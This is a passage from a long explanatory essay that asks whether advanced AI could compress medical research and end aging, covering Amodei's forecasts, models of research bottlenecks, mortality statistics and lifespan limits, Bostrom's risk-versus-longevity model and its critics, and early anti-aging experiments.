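Clinical trials are the most obvious delay. Amodei blames some of it on bureaucracy and a larger part on weak drugs, because a trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed. Drugs that work very well can be approved faster. The mRNA vaccines against COVID reached approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He concludes that medicine could still be transformed within 5 to 10 years if each drug were delayed by about a year, each problem took a few tries, and many problems were tackled in parallel.

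### What Amodei expects, and whether he has revised it

He expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most genetic disease. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more, with some rare and difficult cancers left over. Brain damage from existing Alzheimer's might also be very hard to reverse, so medicine would fall a little short of ending disease even if all these advances happened.

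The cancer figure is more ambitious than the trend he cites for it, a fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent fall would take about 148 years.

Amodei also expects human lifespan to double to about 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so he thinks it is "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again. He concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from saving children and that slowing aging would need different treatments, but he argues that long trends in complicated things usually combine many different causes. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and to turtles that live for 200 years. Once people live to 150, he writes, medicine might reach escape velocity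 for most of those alive today, though there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

In a footnote, he points out that people might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without knowing it, because someone who is 80 when the treatment arrives can't turn 150 for another 70 years. Until then, any claim to have doubled lifespan would be an extrapolation from other measurements.

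According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that if AI can fit a century of biology into 5 to 10 years, and if doubling lifespan would otherwise take a century, then a doubling in 5 to 10 years is "not at all crazy". This conclusion depends mostly on the second condition, because compressing a century of research yields only what that century would have produced. If human scientists would have needed 300 years to double lifespan, a tenfold speed-up would still take 30 years, and if they could never have done it, a speed-up would make no difference.

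There is no sign that Amodei has lowered his estimate since. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he kept his definition of powerful AI, including the remark that the physical world's response time may limit it. In August and September 2026 he was still estimating 5 to 10 years for curing most diseases, according to *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026).

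Amodei has changed how he states the claim. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported his prediction that four kinds of disease would soon be relics, which he made in a 42-minute video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted two differences from his 2024 essay, which started its timeline only once powerful AI existed and set a different goal for each of the four diseases. The word "relics" makes no obvious allowance for rare cancers or for patients whose brains Alzheimer's has already damaged.

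The two versions are consistent if Amodei believes that powerful AI, which he wrote in 2024 could come as early as 2026, has arrived or soon will. But he was also selling shares. In the essay, he wrote that he and Anthropic seldom discussed AI's benefits, partly because doing so can make AI companies look like propagandists. The essay, with its caveats, is the better guide to his reasoning.

### A formula for research time

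Amodei relies on judgment and doesn't break a research project into parts. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, do this with a simple formula:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They apply it to an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Thinking tasks, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, take 24 months. Laboratory work takes 12, of which 3 are spent waiting for a biological process, such as a tumour growing in a mouse. In their most optimistic scenario, AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The thinking then takes 24 ÷ 100 = 0.24 months and that laboratory work takes 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 months. The waiting still takes 3 months, so the total is 3.6 months.

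The project is now ten times faster, and waiting has grown from 8 percent of its length to 83 percent. Making the AI another million times faster would save at most the remaining 0.6 months. Because the 3 months of waiting cannot be shortened, the original 36-month project cannot become more than 12 times faster. In computer science, the same arithmetic is called Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can get when only part of it can be sped up.

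The table gives the length of the project, in months, for each combination that Hebenstreit and colleagues consider.

| | Laboratory work unchanged | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking unchanged | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

AI that reasons brilliantly but doesn't change the laboratory work makes the project about three times faster. Anthropic's partnerships with two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, offer this kind of help. Their scientists use AI agents to relieve bottlenecks in analysis, annotation and coordination, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). A larger speedup would require robots, or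 far better-organised people, to do the laboratory work.

The result depends heavily on the 3 months of waiting, which Hebenstreit and colleagues chose for the example. The same project would become about 21 times faster with 1 month of waiting, but less than 6 times faster with 6 months. So it's partly a coincidence that they and Amodei both arrive at a factor of ten.

### How good are the acceleration factors?

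The acceleration factors come from a literature review in which Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 values from 16 publications. Some are below 3, and the rest are mostly above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for thinking. The team took 2 as realistic for current AI and used the higher values for a future in which AI does expert research with little or no supervision.

The smaller speedups include a 40 percent saving of time on professional writing, and a robotic chemistry system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours where manual work took 120. The largest tend to be for narrow tasks. One program wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Another system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times the estimated manual rate, but it handled 16 samples in parallel, so a scientist who needed the result of one particular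 experiment wouldn't get it 40 times sooner. Some of the other figures are companies' claims about their own products, and one is an anecdote about a PhD student. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call 25 and 100 conservative compared with the highest values in the literature, but those values are best cases, so 25 and 100 can still be optimistic for a whole project.

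They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the optimistic factors with projects they had led themselves. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the factor of 100 was too high. Seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of eight thought 25 was too high for running experiments. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. More of them accepted the estimates for paperwork. Four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing the manuscript.

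Eight people are too few to show what biomedical researchers in general believe. They also judged a technology that doesn't exist by projects completed without it, and specialists can be wrong about such technologies. Their opinions are most useful when they describe specific delays, such as the one involving the 200 blood samples. The doubt about hypotheses is weaker evidence, because a superintelligence would by definition be much better at producing them than any of the eight.

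All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and findings as at least a moderate limit, which raises a difficulty with the word "compressible". Hebenstreit and colleagues treat ethics approval as a thinking task. It takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to studies they cite, so a hundredfold speed-up would cut it to between half a day and a day and a half. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends only about six hours per round on a paper, so the manuscript spends nearly all of that time waiting. Biology doesn't require these delays, but smarter AI doesn't remove them unless journals and ethics boards change how they work. Without those changes, ethics approval alone could take longer than the entire 3.6-month project.

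The same arithmetic applies to new drugs. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* reported that drug development takes 10 to 12 years, a significant part of which goes on laboratory research, animal tests, human trials and approval. It also reported a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could compress a decade of pharmaceutical research into weeks. That is conceivable for finding a molecule. But if human trials and approval took, say, 7 years out of 12, reducing the time for everything else to zero would make drug development only 1.7 times faster.

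### Applying the formula to aging

The formula gives only a small speedup for aging research because the outcome takes years to observe. Suppose that finding a good treatment takes four trials, each of which follows patients for six years and depends on the results of the one before. Follow-up alone takes 24 years, however intelligent the researchers are. If planning and analysis add two years to each trial, the total is 32 years, and AI that thinks 100 times faster reduces it to just over 24.

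Now suppose that a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood marker, shows after one year whether a treatment is working. Four trials then take four years. In this example the marker saves 20 years, while the hundredfold increase in thinking speed saves about 8. Amodei seems to share this priority, since he guesses that the most important thing needed for longer lives is a reliable marker of aging, one that stays reliable even when researchers select treatments for their effect on it. Experiments would have to show whether any current marker meets that standard.

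A superintelligence could also shorten the 24 years by needing fewer rounds, though each round would take just as long. It might choose its first treatment so well that two rounds were enough, or test fifty treatments at once in the first round and combine the best.

How long a round has to last depends on whether the treatment slows aging or reverses it. In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 treated and 10,000 untreated people are all about 70 years old, and their risk of death without treatment is 2 percent a year and doubles every eight years. A treatment that reversed aging by eight years would halve that risk. After one year, roughly 100 treated people and 200 untreated people would have died, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

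If a treatment slowed aging by half, both groups would start at the same risk of death, but the treated group's risk would double every 16 years. After one year, there would be about 202 deaths in the treated group and 207 in the untreated group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After three years, the totals would be about 620 and 660, which is still unconvincing. The benefit would be clear only after about six years, with some 1,280 deaths against 1,460.

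Amodei's point that trials go quickly when a treatment works really well therefore applies to rejuvenation but not to slowing aging, even though slowing it by half would be one of the greatest advances in medical history. The COVID vaccine trials are a poor precedent for testing a treatment that slows aging, because they counted infections during a pandemic and so gathered evidence within months. Harms can also take years to appear, and a regulator might insist on waiting that long even if the benefit was obvious after one year.

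### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reaches a similar headline number from the opposite direction, starting with the total amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The AI equivalent grows much faster because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these trends could support an "AI population" that grows 25-fold every year.

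AI systems currently can't do most of what researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match total human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They argue that from then on, combined human and AI research effort would grow at the same rate as AI research effort.

Progress rises more slowly than research effort. Easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more work, and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Economists often combine these two effects in a formula such as *g* = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β, where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, λ is less than 1 and β is more than 0. If λ were one half, a hundred times as many researchers would at first multiply the growth rate by only ten, and growth would then slow as *A* rose.

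MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this kind to calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years it grows by a factor of almost ten million, enough for more than three centuries of progress at the present rate. The main strength of their argument is that its conclusion would hold even if their estimates of AI growth were badly wrong, because ten million is so far above the 600 required.

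So far the model treats research as pure thinking. To allow for delays from experiments, equipment and physical labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the required effort is ten times larger. Even the conservative scenario easily meets this larger requirement. But they don't derive the factor of ten from any data, and it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Where it can't, as in the six-year trials, increasing the amount of thinking ten-millionfold instead of a thousandfold changes almost nothing, so the size of their margin is no reassurance.

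Their best defence is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. They write that a decade could bring a century's worth of development even if medicine made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. This is a good defence, but it means that their thesis, if true, doesn't show that medicine would advance by a century. They expect medicine to gain a great deal, though less than fields that need few experiments. The world could make a century's worth of progress in a decade and people could still be dying of old age at the end of it, which is outcome 2 in the table above.

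### Could the fixed part shrink?

These models may overestimate how long research must wait for experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues did not model computer simulations replacing experiments on living things, because they found such changes too hard to predict, but they accept that better simulation could change their results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in biochemistry and in the study of how drugs move through the body. They also suggest that when experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones.

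Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised Amodei's essay soon after it appeared. One said he seems to assume AI will stay only a little above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Another asked how anyone could be confident that his bottlenecks have no workaround, given that AI would put more intellectual labour into each of them than civilisation has so far put into any subject. A third suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism in a footnote, where he wrote that he expects AI to build better AI but thinks other factors will limit how much that matters.

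The commenters are right that a step is "non-compressible" only for a given method. A researcher who needs to know whether a drug is toxic to the liver might wait months for an animal study, or get an answer in days from liver cells in a dish. The trial has to take six years only as long as counting deaths is the best way to learn whether a treatment works. Pointing to robots is a weaker reply, because they speed up lab work like pipetting but don't make study subjects age faster.

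Regulators and patients would also have to trust any substitute for waiting, and that is harder than usual for aging. Engineers trust simulations of aircraft because they have compared them with many real flights. Nobody has taken a new anti-aging drug for 30 years, so there would be no real results to compare with a simulation of its effects over that period. The simulation might well be correct, but regulators and patients would have to accept it based on its success with other drugs and shorter periods. Even a superintelligence that was sure of its answer would have to persuade them.

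The most direct test of a simulation would be for its developers to publish predictions before a large human trial reports, including the size of the benefit and the main side effects. The predictions would have to cover many trials and different kinds of drug. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a program that always predicted failure would usually be right. The simulation would therefore have to identify the drugs that succeed. To validate a surrogate endpoint, researchers would need to show that treatments that improve the marker within a year also reduce later deaths, and that this holds for treatments that work in different ways.

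A cruder test would be how long it takes to get from the first human dose to a reliable result. If AI is shrinking the fixed part of research, that time should fall for slow conditions such as Alzheimer's as well as for infections. If companies instead produce ten times as many promising molecules but each still spends the same number of years in trials, AI is speeding up only the part of the work that could already be sped up.

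## Mortality statistics and what ending aging would take

The hypothetical trials above assumed that a 70-year-old's risk of death is 2 percent a year and doubles every eight years, both close to the real figures. We can use real death rates to calculate how much longer people would live if medicine slowed, halted or reversed aging, and compare that with the gain from only curing diseases.

### The Gompertz law

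In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of death grows by roughly the same percentage with every year of age. Statisticians write his law as

*m*(*x*) = *a* × e^(*bx*)

where *m*(*x*) is the mortality rate at age *x*, *a* sets the overall level of risk and *b* sets how steeply it climbs. The risk doubles every 0.693 ÷ *b* years. (Strictly, the law describes the risk at each instant rather than over a whole year, but the two are nearly the same until about 80.)

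In the United States, the chance of dying within the year is 0.22 percent at age 40, 0.88 percent at 60, 4.6 percent at 80 and 13.8 percent at 90 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). The risk rises 63-fold between 40 and 90, doubling about every 8.4 years.

The law doesn't fit children or young adults. American mortality is lowest at age 10, about 1 in 10,000, and rises sevenfold by age 20, mostly because of accidents, suicide and violence. In 1860 another actuary, William Makeham, added a constant *c* to the formula to account for deaths that have little to do with age.

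In the formula, curing a disease mainly lowers *a*. Slowing aging lowers *b*, halting it makes *b* zero from then on, and reversing it lowers *x*. None of these changes removes *c*.

### Slowing, halting or reversing aging at 60

The average 60-year-old American would live another 23.6 years if death rates stayed at their 2024 levels. The life table behind this figure does not predict how death rates will change.

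Suppose a treatment makes this person age at half speed. They would reach a 70-year-old's risk of death at 80, and an 80-year-old's risk at 100. Recalculating from the table gives them about 36 years left, 12 more than without the treatment.

If the treatment halted aging instead, the risk would stay at 0.88 percent a year. With a constant risk, the average time left is 1 divided by the risk, or about 114 years. Half of the people treated would die within 79 years.

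A treatment that restored a 20-year-old's risk of death and kept it there would do far more. That risk is 0.0714 percent a year, which, if constant, gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.000714). Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches the same figure using a rate of about 0.07 percent for healthy people in their early twenties.

The 1,400-year figure mainly reflects how dangerous life is for young people, since most deaths at that age have external causes, so it shouldn't be taken as a biological estimate. The American death rate for 20-year-old women gives about 2,600 years, the rate for men of that age about 970, and the rate for 24-year-olds of both sexes about 1,100.

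The gain in lifespan also depends on keeping the risk of death low. If doctors could make a 60-year-old biologically 20 again, but only once, and the person then aged normally, their remaining life expectancy would be 59.7 years, the same as a 20-year-old's today. They would die at about 120 on average.

The table compares these cases with several kinds of cure, which the next part explains. The figures are calculated from the 2024 life table, except for those in the first row and the one-off reversal.

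| What changes at age 60 | Average years left | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6 | 84 |
| Cancer disappears | about 25.5 | 86 |
| Every death rate halves | 29.5 | 90 |
| Aging runs at half speed | 36 | 96 |
| Every death rate falls by nine-tenths | about 44 | 104 |
| Body returns to 20 once, then ages normally | 59.7 | 120 |
| Aging halts | 114 | 174 |
| Body returns to 20 and stays there | 1,400 | 1,460 |

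### Why a cure for cancer adds about two years

Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. *Mortality in the United States, 2023* (Murphy, Kochanek and colleagues, 2024) ranks it second among causes of death, between heart disease and accidental injuries. Yet if cancer caused a fifth of deaths at every age after 60 and then disappeared, the average 60-year-old would gain only about two years. A newborn would gain somewhat more, because cancer also kills younger people. In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues estimated that gain at roughly three years.

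The gain is small because removing one cause of death leaves the others. A person's total risk of death is the sum of the risks from cancer, heart disease, stroke, infections and everything else, and most of these risks rise steeply with age. Someone saved from cancer at 80 still has a nearly 4 percent chance of dying from another cause that year, and by 90 that chance is about 11 percent a year.

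Under the Gompertz law, the risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so halving every death rate would give everyone the risk of a person about eight years younger. Even this enormous medical achievement would add only about six years to the life of a 60-year-old. Removing a fifth of the risk would be equivalent to making everyone less than three years younger. Each further success would also have to be larger than the last to add the same amount of time.

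Enough cures to prevent nine-tenths of deaths at every age would offset a little over three doublings of the death rate. The average 60-year-old would then live to about 104, if death rates kept rising in the same way beyond 100, which is longer than if they aged at half speed. The average 20-year-old would gain more from aging at half speed from then on, about 44 years compared with about 24 from the cures. They would die at about 124, still well short of the 150-year lifespan Amodei discusses.

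These sums are accurate only if the causes of death are independent, so that a patient cured of cancer is as healthy as anyone else of the same age. The patient might be frailer, which would make the gain smaller. A cure might also repair something that contributes to several diseases, such as chronic inflammation. The gain would then be larger, but the cure would partly be a treatment for aging.

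If most diseases were cured, people might live to about 100 on average, with much less illness, but they would still age and their risk of death would keep doubling as they got older. That would be a wonderful outcome by present standards, but people who say a singularity would end death usually mean more than that.

Rising life expectancy isn't good evidence of slower aging either, because it can rise when fewer young people die, even if old people age as fast as before. American life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years in 2024, to 79.0. Arias and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the improvement to fewer deaths from accidental injuries and only 6.5 percent to fewer cancer deaths.

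### Is there a limit to human lifespan?

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at age 122, had the longest verified lifespan of any person. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* notes that people still disagree about whether her age is roughly the natural limit. Researchers have studied the question using national death records, records of the very old, and blood tests.

Olshansky led the best-known recent study, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, published in *Nature Aging* in 2024. Life expectancy in rich countries had risen by about 30 years over the twentieth century. His team used death records from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia, to test whether it was still rising that fast between 1990 and 2019. They called a gain of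 0.3 years per calendar year "radical".

The study found that gains in life expectancy had slowed and that deaths were increasingly concentrated late in life. This pattern would be expected with competing causes of death, because once few people die young, further gains have to come from the old. *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (Farrelly, 2024) quotes the study's conclusion that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men. At 2024 death rates, only 3.0 percent of American girls and 1.2 percent of boys would reach that age, so the proposed ceiling leaves room for a lot of improvement.

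A 2004 forecast provides a rough check on the slowdown. The demographer James Vaupel, quoted in *In Methuselah's Mould*, said that life expectancy had risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840 and would keep rising at that rate or slightly faster. Japanese women could then expect to live 85 years, and he thought the figure could reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". On that trend, their life expectancy would have reached 90 by 2024, but it was about 87. COVID accounts for some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

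Elisabetta Barbi, Vaupel and colleagues studied 3,836 Italians who had reached 105 and whose ages had been checked against official documents. They reported in *Science* in 2018 that the mortality rate stopped rising after 105 and stayed at roughly 50 percent a year. If the rate never reaches 100 percent, no age is impossible to reach.

Even if the annual risk of death levels off at 50 percent, few people survive much longer. A person of 105 has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of reaching 122 and about a 1 in 34 million chance of reaching 130. Halting aging at 105 would leave a person with about a year and a half to live on average.

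The plateau also does not prove that individual people stop aging. Frailer people tend to die first, so the survivors at each age are increasingly robust, and the average risk of death can level off even while each survivor's own risk keeps rising. In 2018, the biologist Saul Newman showed that quite small error rates in recorded ages could also produce a plateau where none exists. Real 108-year-olds are so rare that a few younger people with wrong birth dates can noticeably lower the apparent death rate. Barbi's team had checked its records carefully, so this objection is weaker against the Italian data than against older studies.

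Timothy Pyrkov and colleagues used a different method in *Nature Communications* in 2021. They combined blood cell counts into a single score of a person's condition and used repeated measurements to see how long the score took to return to normal after a disturbance. Recovery took about two weeks at age 40 and about eight weeks at age 90. When they extended the trend, the recovery time became infinite somewhere between ages 120 and 150. A person of that age would have no resilience left, so any illness or injury would do permanent damage. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites the result as a reported upper limit on human longevity.

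This result is interesting partly because it suggests a mechanism as well as a number. But the limit is beyond the age of nearly everyone who has ever lived, so it depends on the trend keeping the same shape for decades past most of the data. The 30-year range also reflects the extrapolation's uncertainty. The estimate describes people with untreated aging. A drug that shortened recovery times would move the limit, and Pyrkov's co-authors accepted that true anti-aging treatments might do this.

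### What death records can't show

All three studies describe how people age without treatment for aging, so they can't rule out a future treatment. Death records from before doctors first used insulin in 1922 accurately showed that nearly all children with type 1 diabetes died within a few years, but no one could have used those records to predict the effect of insulin.

Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, makes this argument about the record of 122 years. He points out that treatments have extended maximum lifespan in animals, whereas human medicine has so far only treated individual diseases. He adds that even the present maximum may be lower than it has to be, because very old people who fall ill often don't receive thorough care. Their death certificates may just say "old age", which suggests that nobody diagnosed the disease that killed them.

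Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* gives a similar reply to Olshansky's study. It argues that past gains came from medicine that treated the consequences of aging, so an industry that works on the causes should do considerably better over several decades. It also acknowledges that none of this work has reached patients widely and that nobody knows how effective the first treatments will be.

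The reply is sound as far as it goes, but Olshansky's study already largely allowed for it. The study's conclusion applies "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". Some coverage left out that condition. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on a site for longevity enthusiasts, opened by saying that the study had found radical life extension "all but impossible" this century. The study shows that better versions of existing medicine won't be enough to achieve that. Its figures are compatible with expecting superintelligence to produce an entirely new kind of medicine.

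Death records don't give optimists much support either. No limit at 122 has been proven, but that doesn't mean anybody will find a way past that age. The records do offer a way to judge success. A treatment that slowed aging would eventually lengthen the doubling time of death rates among the people who took it, whereas a collection of cures would lower their death rates but leave the doubling time roughly unchanged.

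### Longevity escape velocity and a bet about 2150

The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued for longevity escape velocity in *Escape Velocity* (2004). In a radio debate, the biologist David Sinclair had dismissed worries about extreme life extension because he expected treatments to add only a modest amount, perhaps 30 percent. The bioethicist Leon Kass answered that science doesn't stop at modest successes. De Grey agreed with Kass on this point, although Kass considered extreme life extension a danger and de Grey wanted it.

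Suppose a treatment in 2040 gives a 70-year-old 20 more healthy years. Researchers then have until 2060 to produce a better one, which needs to last only until the next improvement, so the first treatment doesn't have to keep her alive for centuries. The argument's weak point is that each treatment has to arrive in time and deal with whatever damage the earlier ones left unrepaired. If the easiest kinds of damage are fixed first, each later step will be harder, and the patient will be older when she needs it.

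Medicine is far from this pace. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 17.6 more years in 2000 and 19.7 in 2024, a gain of less than a tenth of a year per calendar year. Escape velocity requires more than ten times that. Even the pace that Olshansky and his colleagues considered implausible is less than a third of the pace required.

Reaching escape velocity also wouldn't stop people from dying. If members of a group faced a constant 5 percent annual risk of death, their remaining life expectancy would stay at 20 years, but half of them would be dead within 14 years. Escape velocity protects people well only once their annual risk of death is also low.

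Forecasts differ widely. Kurzweil expects people who look after their health to reach escape velocity around the early 2030s. De Grey has more recently given about even odds that medicine will get there by the later 2030s, and *Ethics of a long life* reports his claim that people who will live for 1,000 years have already been born. On Vaupel's forecast, Japanese women's life expectancy would reach 100 in the 2060s, and Olshansky's study suggests even that is optimistic without treatments for aging. The demographers are extending a past trend, while Kurzweil and de Grey are predicting a break from it. Past mortality data can't settle which is right, but a break large enough to reach escape velocity by 2035 should produce visible gains among old people well before then, and the 2024 American figures show no sign of such a break.

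In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky bet against him, and each put $150 into an investment fund, then another $150 in 2016. If someone aged 150 and of sound mind is alive in 2150, Austad's heirs get the money, and otherwise Olshansky's do. With good returns, the fund could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars by then.

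Austad's bet that someone will reach 150 is a bet on treatments for aging. At the plateau's rate of one death in two each year, an untreated person of 105 would have about 1 chance in 35 trillion of reaching 150. But Austad needs only one person to reach that age, so he could win even if nearly everyone still died before 100.

### How much risk would a longer life justify?

The difference between curing diseases and reversing aging matters for decisions about AI as well as medicine. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might save most of the people who would otherwise die in the future. He asks how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth taking if the only aim were to maximise the life expectancy of people alive now.

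In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If someone launches it, everyone dies immediately with probability *p*, and otherwise everyone has 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because aging remained unsolved, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

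The same formula gives the 60-year-old in the table above a different risk limit for each medical advance. A cure for cancer would justify a risk of about 7 percent, half-speed aging about 34 percent, and halted aging about 79 percent. Only lasting reversal of aging raises the limit above 95 percent. So anyone who uses Bostrom's 97 percent has to believe that superintelligence would achieve the most ambitious of these advances. Bostrom assumes that it would, and his model provides no evidence for it.

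The model also counts every year of life equally, so a small chance of an enormous lifespan can outweigh almost everything else. Suppose that rejuvenation arrives 20 years after a successful launch. An 80-year-old American has less than a 4 percent chance of living that long. Under the formula, she should still accept an 84 percent risk of immediate death, because 4 percent of 1,400 years is several times the nine years she can otherwise expect. Bostrom recognises the general problem, noting that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. One of his later models gives extra years less weight as a life gets longer, which lengthens the recommended wait, though not dramatically.

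Other models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the additional deaths from ordinary causes would outweigh that benefit. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

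The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and considers people's well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept a 95 percent risk of an AI apocalypse, no matter how long a life they might gain. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

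Bostrom has answered some of these objections online. He said he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing separately. The paper also says that the models don't imply any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but not of slogans such as the claim that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, which sounds like a conclusion about what to do. The analogy also leaves out future generations, who would be lost if superintelligence killed everyone but not if a patient died in surgery.

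Even a little concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. In the nine-year example, existing people could expect to live about 774 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 percent to about 16 percent.

Another critic noted that the simple model gives the same result for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a policy of killing 97 percent of people to give the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would consider the policy monstrous. Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the level of risk up to which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the policy would also produce extremely unequal outcomes.

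Critics also complained that he treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face over ten years today.

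## Experiments on slowing or reversing aging

Longevity medicine has moved slowly in people, as Bostrom remarked, but faster in mice. A combination of two existing drugs has lengthened the median lifespan of female mice by about a third, and gene therapy has restored some sight to mice with damaged optic nerves. In October 2026 a company reported the first results from a similar gene therapy in people. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether medicine can slow or reverse aging, but some of the headline figures should be heavily discounted.

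### What an experiment has to show

An experiment is good evidence about aging if the treatment extends the lives of the longest-lived animals or restores a function that an old organ had lost. A higher median lifespan isn't enough, because a drug that prevented one common infection in middle age would raise the median without helping the oldest animals. The age of the oldest animal depends mostly on luck, so researchers often compare the age at which 90 percent of each group has died and treat that as the maximum lifespan.

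Even a longer maximum lifespan doesn't prove that a drug slows aging. Laboratory mice are protected from most infections, and a great many of them develop tumours, so a drug that only delayed cancer could make even the oldest mice live longer. This is one reason to check whether hearts, muscles and eyes also work better. An improved blood marker without longer life or better function is only weak evidence of slower aging.

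### Three accounts of why bodies age

Biologists disagree about what aging is, and their theories predict different things about reversing it.

De Grey and many others think of aging as accumulated damage. Cells die without being replaced, mutations build up in DNA, and the proteins in artery walls stiffen. In this view, aging can be reversed, but each kind of damage needs its own repair, and changing which genes are active would leave much of the damage unrepaired.

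David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who took part in the radio debate with Kass, thinks aging happens mainly because cells lose control over which genes are active. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, and chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging help determine which genes each cell uses. These epigenetic marks drift with age, so a nerve cell, for example, gradually functions less well. In a statement by Life Biosciences (2026), a company he co-founded, Sinclair attributed aging largely to "the loss of epigenetic information, not irreversible damage". If cells keep some record of the youthful pattern, a single treatment could restore many functions at once.

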